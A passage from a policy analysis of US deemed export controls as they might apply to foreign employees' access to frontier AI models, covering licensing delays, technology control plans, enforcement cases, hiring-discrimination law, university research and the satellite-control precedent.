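The Commerce Department has approved many licenses for Chinese nationals. In fiscal 2002 it approved 777 licenses for China, about 310 of which (40 percent) were for deemed exports. But applications involving China take longer and fail more often. In fiscal 2022 they took about 77 days, compared with about 40 for all applications, and the government approved 69.9 percent of them, according to official testimony reported by David Shepardson of Reuters. In the CSIS survey, companies that sold mainly to China reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 for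 the others. These figures mostly cover shipments, so they are only a rough guide to how an application for an engineer would go.

Approval rates also depend on whether they include returned applications. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices*, which covers goods, software and technology but not deemed exports, reports that excluding returned applications raises the rate for China from 73 percent to 93 percent. CSET adds that companies seldom apply when they expect a denial, which also raises the approval rate.

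Waiting for a license does not help with weapons data, since the State Department would refuse it. Just Security suggests that AI companies may have to keep these employees off work meant to elicit weapons information from a model, such as some chemical and biological tests, while still letting them use the model for other purposes. That could exclude some people unnecessarily. For example, a company may bar a Chinese scientist from a whole series of tests because a few answers might contain weapons data, even though BIS might have licensed her for the rest.

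### An illustrative AI lab

This example uses an invented lab with 1,000 technical staff. Of these, 400 are foreign persons, including 120 Chinese nationals, and the lab hires 60 foreign persons a year. The example assumes that BIS requires a license for every foreign person who works with the lab's best model, as Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic did. No such requirement exists today.

The number of new employees waiting at any time equals the number hired each year times the wait in days, divided by 365. A 90-day wait, the legal limit, would leave about 15 people waiting, and a 180-day wait would leave about 30.

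If only Chinese nationals needed licenses, and they made up the same share of new hires as of foreign staff, the lab would hire 18 of them a year. About four would be waiting for a license at any one time if approval took 90 days, and about nine if it took 180.

A sudden order covering all 400 foreign employees would cost much more, because they would all lose access at once. Suppose each employee costs the lab $500,000 a year, including stock, and does a quarter less useful work without the best model. Both numbers are guesses. An engineer who can fall back on an older model might lose less than a quarter, while a researcher whose job is to improve the new one could get almost nothing useful done.

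| Wait for a license | New hires waiting at any time | Staff-years without the model if all 400 must wait | Cost of the lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days (average, fiscal 2023) | 6 | 42 | $5 million |
| 62 days (average, 2025) | 10 | 68 | $8 million |
| 90 days (legal limit) | 15 | 99 | $12 million |
| 180 days | 30 | 197 | $25 million |
| 300 days | 49 | 329 | $41 million |

If the CSIS medians applied to people, the 120 Chinese nationals would each wait 210 days and the 280 other foreign employees 135 days. The lab would lose about 173 staff-years of access. Chinese nationals would account for 40 percent of that loss but make up 30 percent of the foreign staff.

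The calculation leaves out the effect on BIS. Four hundred applications are more than the lab's ordinary hiring would produce in six years, and more than a quarter of all the deemed export applications BIS received in 2022. Three labs of this size would raise that year's total by about 80 percent. BIS could reduce the work by letting a company list many employees on one application, or avoid it with a general license, which covers a group without individual applications. Otherwise the queue would probably grow, and people applying for jobs in chip making or aerospace would wait longer too.

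In June, Anthropic's order lasted 18 days. For the invented lab, an order that long would mean about 20 staff-years without the model and cost about $2.5 million. The normal licensing process would not have helped much, because the first two stages of review can take 39 days even when every department agrees.

A license for one model can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on November 9. If the company had applied on June 12 for an employee to use Fable 5, the 90-day limit would have fallen on September 10, around the time Fable 5.1 came out. A 180-day review would have ended on December 9, a month after the release of Fable 5.2. Staff often work with a model before its release, so the employee would also have missed the period when her work could most easily have changed the model.

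BIS could write a license that covers later versions of the same model. But it would be approving access to models that nobody had built or tested yet, and officials would worry most about a new version's abilities. If BIS insisted on reviewing each version, the lab would have to apply again for its foreign staff every few months, and at current speeds some of those employees would always be at least one version behind their American colleagues.

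## Technology control plans in practice

An employer has to keep the engineer away from the chip file until her license arrives, and afterwards from any controlled technology the license doesn't cover. A technology control plan describes in writing how the employer will do this.

Some employers must have a technology control plan. In 2002, GAO found that companies with deemed export licenses had to write security procedures and send the Commerce Department a copy. Pentagon rules require a plan from some contractors under foreign ownership or influence, and from contractors that hire foreign nationals, according to the U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan*. Universities may ask for one when a sponsor supplies controlled information or when a project runs under a license, according to Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans*.

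### The six elements

In a technology control plan, BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The ITAR specify few exact measures, according to a guide from the University of South Alabama, which advises researchers to start from a template and adapt it to the project. The Defense Security Service, the Pentagon agency that used to supervise contractors' security, published one such template for companies, the *Sample Technology Control Plan*.

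**Management commitment** is a statement that the organization will follow the rules, with the names of the people responsible. At a university, these include the export control officer and the professor who leads the project. At least one person named needs the authority to hold a project until it has a license.

The plan also has to identify what it protects and from whom. A full plan at the University of Pittsburgh lists the controlled technologies, the project's sponsors, and the name and nationality of every participant. For some projects, the university sends the lead researcher a shorter acknowledgment form that explains what is controlled and how to avoid a violation.

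**Physical security** keeps people away from rooms and equipment. The Pentagon's sample plan suggests escorts, separate work areas and badges that mark the holder as a foreign national, and leaves the details to each company. The engineer's badge might open the front door and the cafeteria but not the laboratory where her colleagues test the chip. If a project uses equipment that outsiders must not see, Purdue University's *Elements of a Technology Control Plan* requires a record of where it is and how staff operate it.

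**Information security** controls who can open and share files. The company keeps the chip designs on a restricted server, gives accounts only to people on the approved list, and limits printing, copying and email.

Employers start personnel screening by checking each person's citizenship and immigration status and comparing their name against the government's lists of restricted parties. Some also ask about ties to particular countries.

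Under the Pentagon's sample plan, foreign employees attend a briefing on the information they may see and sign a nondisclosure statement. Colleagues who work with them get a copy of the plan and their own briefing. The colleagues need the training more, because under export law they would be the ones releasing controlled information.

**Self-evaluation** means checking that people follow the plan, through anything from a full audit to a much lighter check. The forms at UMBC, a public university in Maryland, include a yearly certification that a project has kept to its plan, but the reliability of that certification depends on the person who signs it.

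### What a plan can stop

Technology control plans are good at preventing accidents, as when someone attaches the wrong drawing to an email, shares a folder with the whole department, or leaves a design on a whiteboard where a visitor can read it. Locked rooms and account permissions prevent many of these mistakes because nobody is trying to get around them. They also stop casual access, such as an employee browsing a shared drive out of curiosity.

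A determined insider is much harder to stop. An employee who is allowed to open a file can photograph the screen. US citizens also get the least scrutiny under a plan built around nationality, although the three men whose prosecutions the State Department discussed in 2011 were all naturalized citizens. A plan can't do much, either, if the person running it is dishonest. A trade compliance specialist at a Boeing subsidiary fabricated five export licenses in 2018, and the company relied on them to ship engine parts to Portugal and Turkey.

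When a project ends, the employer can close accounts and collect documents, but a technology control plan cannot remove what an employee has learned. After two years of licensed work on a chip, an engineer knows how to make it, and she takes that knowledge with her if she moves to a company in Shanghai. Commerce could require her employer to record whether she left before becoming a permanent resident, but officials would learn only that she had gone.

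Conversation is difficult to control because employees have to monitor it themselves. Suppose a foreign national's license lets her work on chips up to a certain level of performance. A colleague explaining a design problem over lunch would have to know that limit and stop when he reached it. If he didn't, nobody else would be likely to find out.

### How the government checked

GAO's 2002 audit is the most detailed public account of what happens after Commerce approves a deemed export license. The standard security conditions, which an interagency group wrote in 1997, barred foreign employees from helping to design computers above a set performance limit and from seeing technical data on advanced microprocessors. They also barred "unmonitored use of high-performance computers", an early attempt to control the use of a tool as well as access to information about it.

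Commerce rejected almost no applications, so it relied heavily on these conditions. Defense Department officials told GAO that without the conditions they would recommend rejecting many applications. Many licenses stated that Commerce would monitor compliance, and officials at Defense and State presumed that it did.

GAO interviewed agents from all eight of Commerce's enforcement field offices and officials at 11 companies that held licenses. Both groups said Commerce rarely visited companies to check compliance. The department only confirmed that a company had submitted its security procedures. Commerce officials told GAO that the licensing system assumes companies are honest and that some conditions could not be enforced. Their staff could not tell whether the features on a chip were smaller than a license allowed or verify what coworkers said to each other.

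GAO recommended setting up a program of checks aimed at the riskiest licenses and replacing unenforceable conditions. Commerce insisted that its monitoring was effective but conceded that it was "currently impossible to fully monitor" every condition. It said it had begun discussing more realistic conditions with other departments.

The GAO audit shows that the government was not checking, but it does not establish whether the plans worked. GAO did not look for leaks inside the companies, so it could not say how many there were. No public study appears to have compared employers with and without plans.

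The Commerce inspector general's 2004 audit adds a little evidence, since the open fermenter rooms at two universities directly showed weak physical security. BIS now has more to monitor because employers file more deemed export applications than they did in 2001. It has also given employers less help. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties are rising.

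### Four enforcement cases

Most public information about failed controls comes from companies that reported their own violations, including the four in this table. It omits violations that nobody noticed or that companies kept quiet.

| | Violations | Involving access by foreign employees or contractors | Penalty | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intevac (2014) | 5 | 5 | $115,000 | $23,000 |
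| Boeing (2024) | 199 | 127 | $51 million | $256,000 |
| RTX (2024) | 750 | Some; no total published | $200 million | $267,000 |
| Precision Castparts (2024) | 24 | 24 | $3 million | $125,000 |

BIS brought the Intevac case under the EAR, and the State Department brought the others under the ITAR, which partly explains why Intevac paid so much less.

Intevac, in Santa Clara, California, makes equipment for manufacturing hard disk drives. It gave a Russian engineer a login to a server that held controlled drawings and blueprints, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc*. The company knew it needed a license by June 5, 2007, when it applied for one. It left his access open while the application was pending, and BIS charged it with three more violations for that period. The license arrived on September 20, 107 days later.

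Intevac could have avoided those three charges by suspending one account. The government was willing to let the engineer have the drawings, so the harm to security was probably small, but the company was still penalized for not waiting for approval. In May 2010, an employee at its Chinese subsidiary used a company login to open a file containing the same kind of technology on the California server. Intevac's files were identifiable and stored in one place, which made them the easiest kind for a plan to protect, but the company did not use the most basic control.

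The law firm Wiggin and Dana pointed out that the settlement never explicitly states that the Russian engineer opened the files. Under BIS's 2016 rule, potential access is not a release, so the agency would probably need evidence that he opened them. A company that keeps good access logs can now use them in its defense.

Boeing had a much larger library to protect, a digital repository of technical documents that served offices around the world. Between 2013 and 2017, three employees in China downloaded weapons data from it 25 times, according to the U.S. State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter*. The files concerned the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and two missiles, among other systems. Staff and contractors in 18 other countries and territories made another 80 unauthorized downloads. The government concluded that some of the exports to China had harmed national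 security.

These were exports abroad, but the weakness would have been the same in an American office. Boeing's controls were wrongly scoped because it kept files with different restrictions in a library open to employees with different permissions. Its records were also incomplete, so it could not establish how many people had made the 80 downloads or where one of the downloads had taken place.

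Boeing had rules at its engineering center in India, but staff did not follow them. In October 2019, the company sent five Indian employees weapons data on the new Air Force One aircraft in a larger delivery of civilian technology. Boeing promised training and better procedures, but ten months later an employee forwarded two people at the center an email with more controlled documents about the same aircraft.

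The third company, RTX, makes aircraft systems and missiles. Staff at its Collins Aerospace business misunderstood the tests for what counts as weapons data, according to an account on JD Supra. As a result, Chinese employees in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and in Shanghai received data related to the E-3 radar plane, the F-22 and a military transport aircraft. The Aviationist's *RTX Fined $200M for Leak of F-22, F-35, B-2, E-3* (2024) quotes the charging letter, which blamed the worst violations on "pervasive ITAR compliance weaknesses" at Rockwell Collins, the business's predecessor. Restricted servers and badges would not have prevented this, because the company had wrongly decided that the data did not need them.

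RTX employees also took company laptops holding weapons data to Lebanon, Russia and Iran. One tried to use his on a personal trip to Saint Petersburg. The problem was where the laptops went, so a rule about which nationalities may open a file would not have prevented these cases. A plan can cover this risk with a check before travel, and UMBC's forms include a letter for travelers to certify.

The most recent published settlement that rests entirely on employee access is with Precision Castparts, an Oregon manufacturer. The company bought Mold Masters, reviewed its compliance, and found that Mold Masters "lacked adequate internal controls" to keep weapons data from foreign employees, JD Supra reports. Workers from Bhutan, Burundi, El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico and Peru had handled tools and wax patterns for casting turbine blades, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$3 million penalty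 remedial actions required for export violations*.

A company spokesman told the Oregon newspaper Daily Tidings that the workers could legally hold their jobs but were not "U.S. persons" under export law. An ordinary check of work papers would have cleared them. Mold Masters lacked controls where it needed them, and its new owner found the problem only by checking for it. The State Department suspended $1 million of the $3 million so the company could spend it on compliance.

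Two larger settlements in 2026 mostly concerned transfers abroad. GE Aerospace agreed to pay $36 million for 116 violations, including sending a Chinese supplier data on a military jet engine, according to Lexology's *GE Aerospace to pay $36m for alleged US export breaches* (2026). BAE Systems' US subsidiary agreed to pay the same amount for 104 violations. In its disclosures, the subsidiary blamed thin written procedures, inexperienced compliance staff and poor tracking of its permissions, according to Lester's *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026).

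Employees can also expose a failure that their employer has not reported. A whistleblower sued Swiss Automation, a maker of defense parts, alleging among other things that it let many foreign persons see controlled drawings without permission. The company settled with the Justice Department, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The claims about foreign staff remain allegations.

### How well AI models fit

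A technology control plan works best when the controlled item is easy to identify, sits in one place, and is needed by few people. Intevac's drawings met the first two conditions, and one change to an account would have protected them. Boeing's library held too many kinds of files and had too many users. RTX could not reliably identify what it had to protect, and at Mold Masters the controlled information was built into objects on a factory floor.

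Model weights fit the description well. They are a known set of files that can be identified without anyone reading them, and few employees need to copy them. The files for a leading model are very large, so an unusual transfer should stand out in network records. Weights fit the "one place" part of the description less well, because a company serving many customers runs copies on many machines, often in rented data centers. The company can still list those machines and restrict who administers them.

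Technology control plans are poorly suited to protecting training methods. A company can restrict access to its code and design documents, but researchers who have spent a year improving a model remember what worked. In AI, this knowledge may be worth as much as the files. Researchers discuss successful techniques throughout the workday, and a single sentence about one could save a competitor months of experiments.

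An unreleased model is easy to identify and runs on the company's own servers, so the company can switch access on or off for each account. Restricting access is still difficult because so many employees use the model. A chip company's plan can put ten people in a separate room and leave everyone else's job unchanged, but a similar barrier around an AI company's best model takes a daily tool away from everyone outside it. A less drastic approach is the old license condition on high-performance computers, which let foreign employees use the machine while the company monitored them. Commerce had trouble verifying compliance with its conditions in 2002, but an AI company's servers can record every prompt.

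Technology control plans are least suited to model answers, which nobody can label in advance or store in a restricted folder. Collins Aerospace misclassified data about known aircraft parts for years, even with specialists on staff and written rules. An AI company would have to classify new text every time an employee used the model for sensitive work, and the employee could paste the answer into an email or a chat before anyone had checked it. Just Security therefore proposes logging the model's inputs and outputs, whereas other industries log access to stored files. Such logs can help the company detect and report a release of controlled information to a foreign employee, but only after it has happened.

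## Effects on hiring and research

Technology control plans cover people who already work for a company, but export rules also influence whom the company hires and which students a professor lets join a project. An employer that avoids the rules by hiring someone else files no license application, so the decision doesn't appear in licensing figures. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, audits and interviews.

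### The question on the visa petition

Before an engineer from China can start work on an H-1B visa, her employer has to file Form I-129 with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). Since February 2011, Part 6 of the form has required the employer to certify that it has reviewed the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and that it either needs no license to release technology to the worker or will withhold the technology until it has one. *Revised Form I-129 Form Requires Petitioners Certify Compliance with Export Controls* (2011), a joint fact sheet from the Commerce and State departments' export offices, BIS and DDTC, explains the certification. The requirement also covers H-1B1 visas for professionals from Chile and Singapore, L-1 visas for transfers within a multinational company, and O-1A visas for people with extraordinary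 ability in fields such as science.

USCIS added Part 6 in response to GAO's reports on technology reaching foreign workers, according to the CIS Ombudsman's *Telecon Recap*, official notes of a March 2011 call with Commerce officials. The form requires employers to consider export controls before a hire, when they know least about what the person will do. A Commerce official advised companies that could not yet tell whether a new employee would see controlled technology to make their best determination and explain that determination elsewhere on the form. Commerce suggested that companies waiting for a license use electronic and physical barriers, instructions to colleagues, and weekly reports confirming that the employee had no access.

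Part 6 is a weak check on employers. USCIS planned to send questions only to employers who left it blank, and in 2011 it was still discussing with Commerce whether to pass on the answers. The form does not cover foreign graduates who work on their student visas, although the deemed export rule does. A consulting firm that places an engineer with a chip maker must complete the certification, but the chip maker needs the license because it would release the technology.

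Most employers can say that they need no license. The University of Illinois tells its departments that the licensing requirements affect "only a small percentage of petitioners", because most technology is not controlled. Universities still have to check, and Carnegie Mellon University's *H-1B Visa Reviews* describes an export review linked to the form.

AI companies can usually certify that a foreign hire needs no export license, but that certification can become outdated within days. On June 11, 2026, Anthropic could have certified that a new engineer from India needed no license to work with Fable 5, but two days later it would have had to certify that the same engineer needed one. An H-1B petition can cover three years of work, and BIS can send an "is informed" letter imposing a license requirement at any time during that period.

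### Whom an employer may turn away

An employer that would need a license for a foreign engineer may find it easier to hire someone else. However, the Immigration and Nationality Act, in *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, bars employers with more than three employees from refusing to hire or firing a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. Protected individuals include US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders, but not people on temporary work visas.

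The engineer, who is on an H-1B visa, does not have this protection, so a company can reject her to avoid applying for a license. It has less freedom to choose among visa holders, because federal law also bans discrimination by national origin. A company that hires Canadians on H-1B visas and rejects every Chinese applicant is taking a legal risk. It could argue that only the Chinese hires would need licenses, but that defense is much weaker for a job that involves no controlled technology.

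Export law borrows its definition of a protected person from the same section of the INA, so the two laws mostly fit together.

| Status | License to see controlled technology | Protected from citizenship discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Not needed | Yes |
| Green-card holder | Not needed | Yes, unless they put off applying for citizenship |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Not needed | Yes |
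| H-1B or student visa holder | Depends on the technology and the country | No |

Green-card holders who do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible lose the INA's protection, but they never need an export license. An employer could therefore reject someone who had held a green card for ten years without applying for citizenship, even though it would have no export-control reason to do so.

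Anyone the INA protects can see controlled technology without a license, so an employer never has to choose between the two laws when deciding whom to hire. Checking status is harder. The company has to learn an employee's status to comply with export rules, but the INA forbids it to let that status influence the hiring of protected people or to demand unnecessary documents to establish it.

The penalties have traditionally pushed companies to exclude too many people. For a first order, the INA sets a civil penalty of $250 to $2,000, before inflation adjustments, for each person an employer discriminated against. In the four export cases described earlier, companies paid between $23,000 and $267,000 per violation, and export violations can also be crimes. A cautious lawyer who compares only those amounts might well advise a company to hire only citizens.

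### The guidance and the General Motors settlement

In April 2023 the Justice Department published advice for employers who must comply with both export control and anti-discrimination laws, and it revised the text in March 2024. *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) states that neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains any hiring requirement. The department advises employers not to tell applicants that export rules require a certain citizenship, and to make clear that "U.S. persons" include more than US citizens.

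The department also advises employers to keep the export check separate from Form I-9, which they use to verify that a new hire may work in the United States. Employees choose which documents to show for the form, and many choose ones that don't show citizenship, such as a driver's license with a Social Security card. An export check usually requires citizenship information. The department therefore recommends checking only people whose jobs involve controlled items, telling them why, and storing the papers separately from the I-9 records.

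General Motors had combined its export-control check with its check that new hires were allowed to work. According to the Justice Department, from July 2019 to May 2021 the company required specific and unnecessary documents from newly hired non-citizens to prove that they could work. Until at least September 2021, it also required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, although a green card alone is enough for the export check. The company agreed to pay $365,000, train its staff and separate the two checks.

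The $20 million settlement General Motors reached in 2004 was partly for giving foreign employees too much access. In 2023 the company paid far less for asking them for too much paperwork. The difference fits the incentive for employers to be overcautious.

In an earlier and smaller case, Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 and agreed to remove citizenship requirements from its job postings, according to the Justice Department. The department noted that neither set of export rules authorizes employers to hire only citizens and green-card holders.

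### The SpaceX lawsuit

SpaceX builds rockets, which ITAR controls, so it has more reason than most companies to worry about foreign staff. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued it, alleging that it discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying, and refused to consider or hire them, from at least September 2018 to May 2022. The company had said in job postings and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The department alleged that SpaceX hired nobody else in the first two years of that period. According to the complaint, only one of the more than 10,000 people hired over the whole period had identified himself as having asylum.

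The SpaceX jobs included rocket engineers and software developers, but also cooks, baristas and dishwashers. Food service workers rarely need to see rocket designs, so if the allegations were right, the breadth of the policy suggests a blanket rule rather than a judgment about the access each job required. SpaceX denied wrongdoing.

No judge decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. The company argued that the Justice Department's in-house court was unconstitutional, and a federal court in Texas stopped the proceedings in November 2023, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023). The case then stalled for more than a year, Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025) reported.

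In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office with SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as an adviser, the department asked to end the case. Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) reported that the department sought a dismissal with prejudice, which bars the government from bringing the charges again. The in-house judge granted the dismissal on February 24, and the Texas court then dismissed SpaceX's own suit as moot, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*.

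The statute the department relied on has not changed, so a refugee whom a company turns away can still file a charge. But the largest case over how far export rules excuse a hiring policy ended without resolving that question, and other employers learned that they could halt such a case by challenging the court.

### Enforcement since 2025

The Justice Department now uses the same law mainly against companies that prefer foreign workers. It relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025. According to the department, one early settlement, over job advertisements that excluded US workers, was for $71,916. Settlement amounts have grown since then.

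In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department claims that it had discriminated against US workers (*Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*). The case concerned PERM, which requires employers to try in good faith to recruit a US worker before sponsoring a foreign worker for a green card. The department said OpenAI left these jobs off its careers website, made applicants mail paper forms, and advertised on the radio late at night. Fewer than ten positions were at issue, so the payment was more than $320,000 per position. The settlement was the thirteenth under the department's initiative against such discrimination.

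Instacart, a grocery delivery company, agreed in October to a $5 million settlement of federal claims that it discriminated against US-born job seekers, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart settles federal claims of discrimination against US-born job seekers* (2026). The company said it had followed the law. Facebook reached a similar settlement in 2021, and Apple did in 2023.

| Company | What the government objected to | Settlement |
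|---|---|---|
| Honda Aircraft | Citizenship requirements in job postings | $44,626 |
| General Motors (2023) | Unnecessary documents from non-citizens | $365,000 |
| Facebook (2021) | Favoring visa holders | $14 million |
| Apple (2023) | Favoring visa holders | $25 million |
| OpenAI (2026) | Favoring visa holders | $3.2 million |
| Instacart (2026) | Favoring visa holders | $5 million |

Since the government dropped its suit against SpaceX, there appear to have been no new public cases on behalf of refugees or green-card holders whom a company excluded because of export rules.

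A ruling in August 2026 limits what counts as a violation. An administrative law judge dismissed a complaint by the campaign group U.S. Tech Workers about Boston Consulting Group's part in a job board for H-1B holders, finding that discriminatory advertising alone "does not represent a discrete cause of action under the INA". Thirteen Republican members of Congress asked the Justice Department to reconsider, but Attorney General Todd Blanche let the ruling stand, according to INDIA New England News' *US Justice Department Lets Ruling Stand on H-1B-Only Job Advertisements* (2026). By the same reasoning, a posting that wrongly cites export rules to demand US citizenship would be evidence of discrimination but not a violation by itself.

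The OpenAI settlement indirectly affects how AI companies can respond to the deemed export rule. A green card permanently removes the need for a license, so a company that expects export controls on its models has a strong reason to sponsor its foreign researchers early. Sponsorship requires a recruitment process that the department is now policing. Rushing that process risks a discrimination case, but until employees get green cards, a single letter could cut off their access.

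The June order could also have led employers to make the mistake the department had accused SpaceX of making. A manager who believed the early reports that only US citizens could use the models might have stopped recruiting refugees and green-card holders for jobs that involved the models. Switching off a green-card holder's account would probably not by itself have violated this part of the INA, which covers hiring, recruiting and firing but not the tools people use at work.

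### How universities keep their research open

Universities face less pressure over whom they hire, because most of their work falls under the exclusion for fundamental research. A university loses the exclusion if it lets a sponsor veto publication, and under the ITAR it can also lose it by accepting government limits on who may take part. Universities therefore protect their foreign students mainly by checking contracts for these terms.

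GAO visited 13 universities in 2006 and described what they did when a sponsor proposed such limits. Most screened contracts and grants before signing. When they found a restrictive clause, some tried to negotiate its removal, and officials said they had to do so increasingly often. One standard Defense Department clause barred a contractor from releasing even unclassified information outside its organization without approval. If the sponsor would not agree to a change, several universities sometimes turned down the funding.

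Some projects involved controlled information that no negotiation could remove. Universities handled these in one of the following ways:

- They staffed the project only with people who needed no license. One university chose citizens and green-card holders because it wanted to avoid applying.
- They moved the work to a laboratory off campus, run by the university or the sponsor. All six university-run laboratories that GAO visited used badges, passwords or similar controls, which were less common on the main campuses.
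- They applied for a license, but hardly ever. Of the 865 deemed export licenses that Commerce processed in fiscal 2006, 99.7 percent came from industry, which leaves two or three for everyone else.

A student from India who is left off a project in this way receives no denial, does not appear in any statistics, and may not even learn that the project existed. GAO's interviews show that some universities turned down money or excluded students, but GAO did not count how often this happened, and it warned that the 13 universities in its study did not represent the whole academic community.

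The uncertainty comes partly from the government. In 2020 GAO visited nine universities and interviewed four associations that together represented more than 180 research universities. Officials told the auditors that Defense Department staff misunderstood fundamental research, which limited the work universities could do for the department. The department admitted that some of its officials had interpreted the rules inconsistently. If a contracting officer wrongly treats an open project as restricted, the university has to change the officer's mind or give up either the grant or the foreign students on the project.

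Universities also get little help with export controls. In fiscal 2019, BIS took part in more than 80 outreach events, six of them for universities, and its State Department counterpart took part in 52, two of them for universities. Two universities told GAO that professors do not think of themselves as exporters, and one compliance officer found it hard to explain deemed exports in an open academic setting.

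Misjudging whether research is export-controlled can have serious consequences. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, let graduate students from China and Iran work on an Air Force project to improve drones. He maintained that the work was not controlled. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Unlike ordinary science, the project was weapons research under a contract with export restrictions, but the case gave other professors a reason to exclude foreign students when they were unsure whether the rules applied.

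An AI developer could put a university in the same position without a government contract. If it offered a computer science professor early access to a restricted model on condition that no foreign person used it, the university would have to refuse, as it might refuse a defense contract, or let the professor use the model with only some members of the laboratory.

### Is the burden overstated?

The audits also contain evidence that the rules require little of universities. Seven of the nine that GAO visited in 2020 had compliance practices that broadly followed government guidelines, although some had gaps in training, internal audits, risk assessments or their manuals. More than 1.2 million foreign students were enrolled in the United States in 2018, and very few could have needed a license for coursework or for research their professors meant to publish.

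Commerce and State officials worried more that universities were applying for too few licenses. They told GAO in 2006 that universities might be misreading the exclusion, partly because so few applied despite having so many foreign students. On this view, the low number of applications is a security warning, and the universities that complain about the burden of licensing bear little of it. GAO recommended that the two departments find out which campuses were at risk. By 2022 the government had done so only in part. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities for outreach using a single risk factor.

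The violations that universities have reported look modest. In a ten-year review, BIS found that the most common kind was illegal exports of biohazards, with at least 12 disclosures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). The shipments included small vials of dengue virus, and most of the senders had not understood the rules. Princeton agreed in 2021 to pay $54,000 for sending pathogen strains abroad without licenses. The disclosures probably understate unlicensed releases, because a laboratory can look up what it has mailed, but nobody keeps a record of what a professor explained to students at a whiteboard.

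The strongest evidence that the burden on industry is small remains the low number of licenses and the high approval rate. But both figures cover only employers who applied, so they cannot show how many employers decided that a foreign candidate was not worth the trouble. The SpaceX complaint alleged that this happened on a large scale to people who did not need a license.

The best-known case against the controls is *Beyond Fortress America* (2009), a report by a National Academies committee led by John Hennessy, then Stanford's president, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. The report argued that rules from the Cold War now harmed the security they were meant to protect. Much of the best science happened abroad, it argued, so keeping foreigners away from American research also kept Americans away from foreign research. It recommended that officials presume openness,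 let controls expire unless someone justified them again, and drop controls on technology legally sold elsewhere.

The committee recommended keeping the fundamental research exclusion and separately proposed visa changes, such as giving foreign graduates more time to find work. It relied on expert judgment and examples, and did not estimate how many researchers or projects the rules had driven away. Most of its members came from institutions that the rules inconvenienced, though Scowcroft and other former security officials had less reason to take the universities' side.

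### What happened to satellites

Satellites are the clearest case of the government tightening controls on a whole industry and later loosening them. In the mid-1990s the Commerce Department took over export controls on most commercial communications satellites. Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, and the satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate. A congressional inquiry concluded that China had gained knowledge useful for its missiles. Congress ordered satellites and their parts moved to the State Department's Munitions List, effective March 1999.

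A satellite maker now needed State Department approval before its engineers could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, insurer or employee. The rules covered even ordinary objects. When Bigelow Aerospace sent an experimental space module to Russia for launch, it had to post guards over the module's aluminum stand, which one of its executives compared to a coffee table.

Critics most often cite market share. The Economist reported in 2008 that American companies had held an average of 83 percent of the commercial satellite market before the change and 50 percent afterwards. The timing fits, but it does not prove that the rules caused the fall. The telecommunications crash cut satellite orders after 2000, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. With only a few dozen large satellites on order in a typical year, a handful of contracts could also shift the percentages considerably.

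In a 2014 Commerce Department survey, space companies estimated that export controls had cost them roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012. Companies can only guess why a customer went elsewhere, and the respondents wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to overstate their losses. Even the higher figure was small compared with the industry's total revenue, much of which came from the US government.

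There is better evidence that the rules created competition. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space sold satellites advertised as free of ITAR parts, and China bought several and launched them on its own rockets. But in 2013 the American company Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle State Department charges over exports of electronic parts, some of which had ended up in those satellites. The rules therefore cost American manufacturers sales and did not fully keep American components away from China.

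The 1999 change also covered scientific satellites, so university researchers lost more than their small part in the industry would suggest. Publishing their results did not fully protect them, because the ITAR restrict "defense services" as well as information. A defense service includes helping a foreign person to design, test or operate a controlled item, so a professor who taught a foreign student to assemble a research satellite could be providing one. In 2020, two universities told GAO that researchers still struggled with this idea because they did not think of their work as a service.

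The State Department gave universities an exemption in 2002, limited mainly to people from NATO countries, the European Union and other close allies. It did not cover students from China or India, who made up much of the foreign enrollment in engineering. At a National Academies workshop in 2007, space scientists described professors who avoided foreign partners, or kept foreign students away from hardware, because they were unsure what the rules allowed. Nobody appears to have counted how many students were kept away.

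A law signed in January 2013 let the president return satellites to Commerce's control, and most commercial and scientific ones moved back in 2014. This helped British engineers on American satellite projects a great deal, because Commerce goes by a person's most recent citizenship and makes exceptions for allies. Little changed for Chinese engineers, because the same law kept the ban on exporting satellites to China, and Commerce treats license applications for Chinese nationals accordingly.

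The satellite restriction lasted more than 15 years, although manufacturers and scientists complained about it almost from the start. Congress had imposed it, so removing it took an act of Congress. The order on Anthropic's models came from one official, who could withdraw it in 18 days. If Congress wrote a control on AI models into law, companies would have good reason to expect it to last closer to as long as the satellite restriction did.

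### What economists have measured

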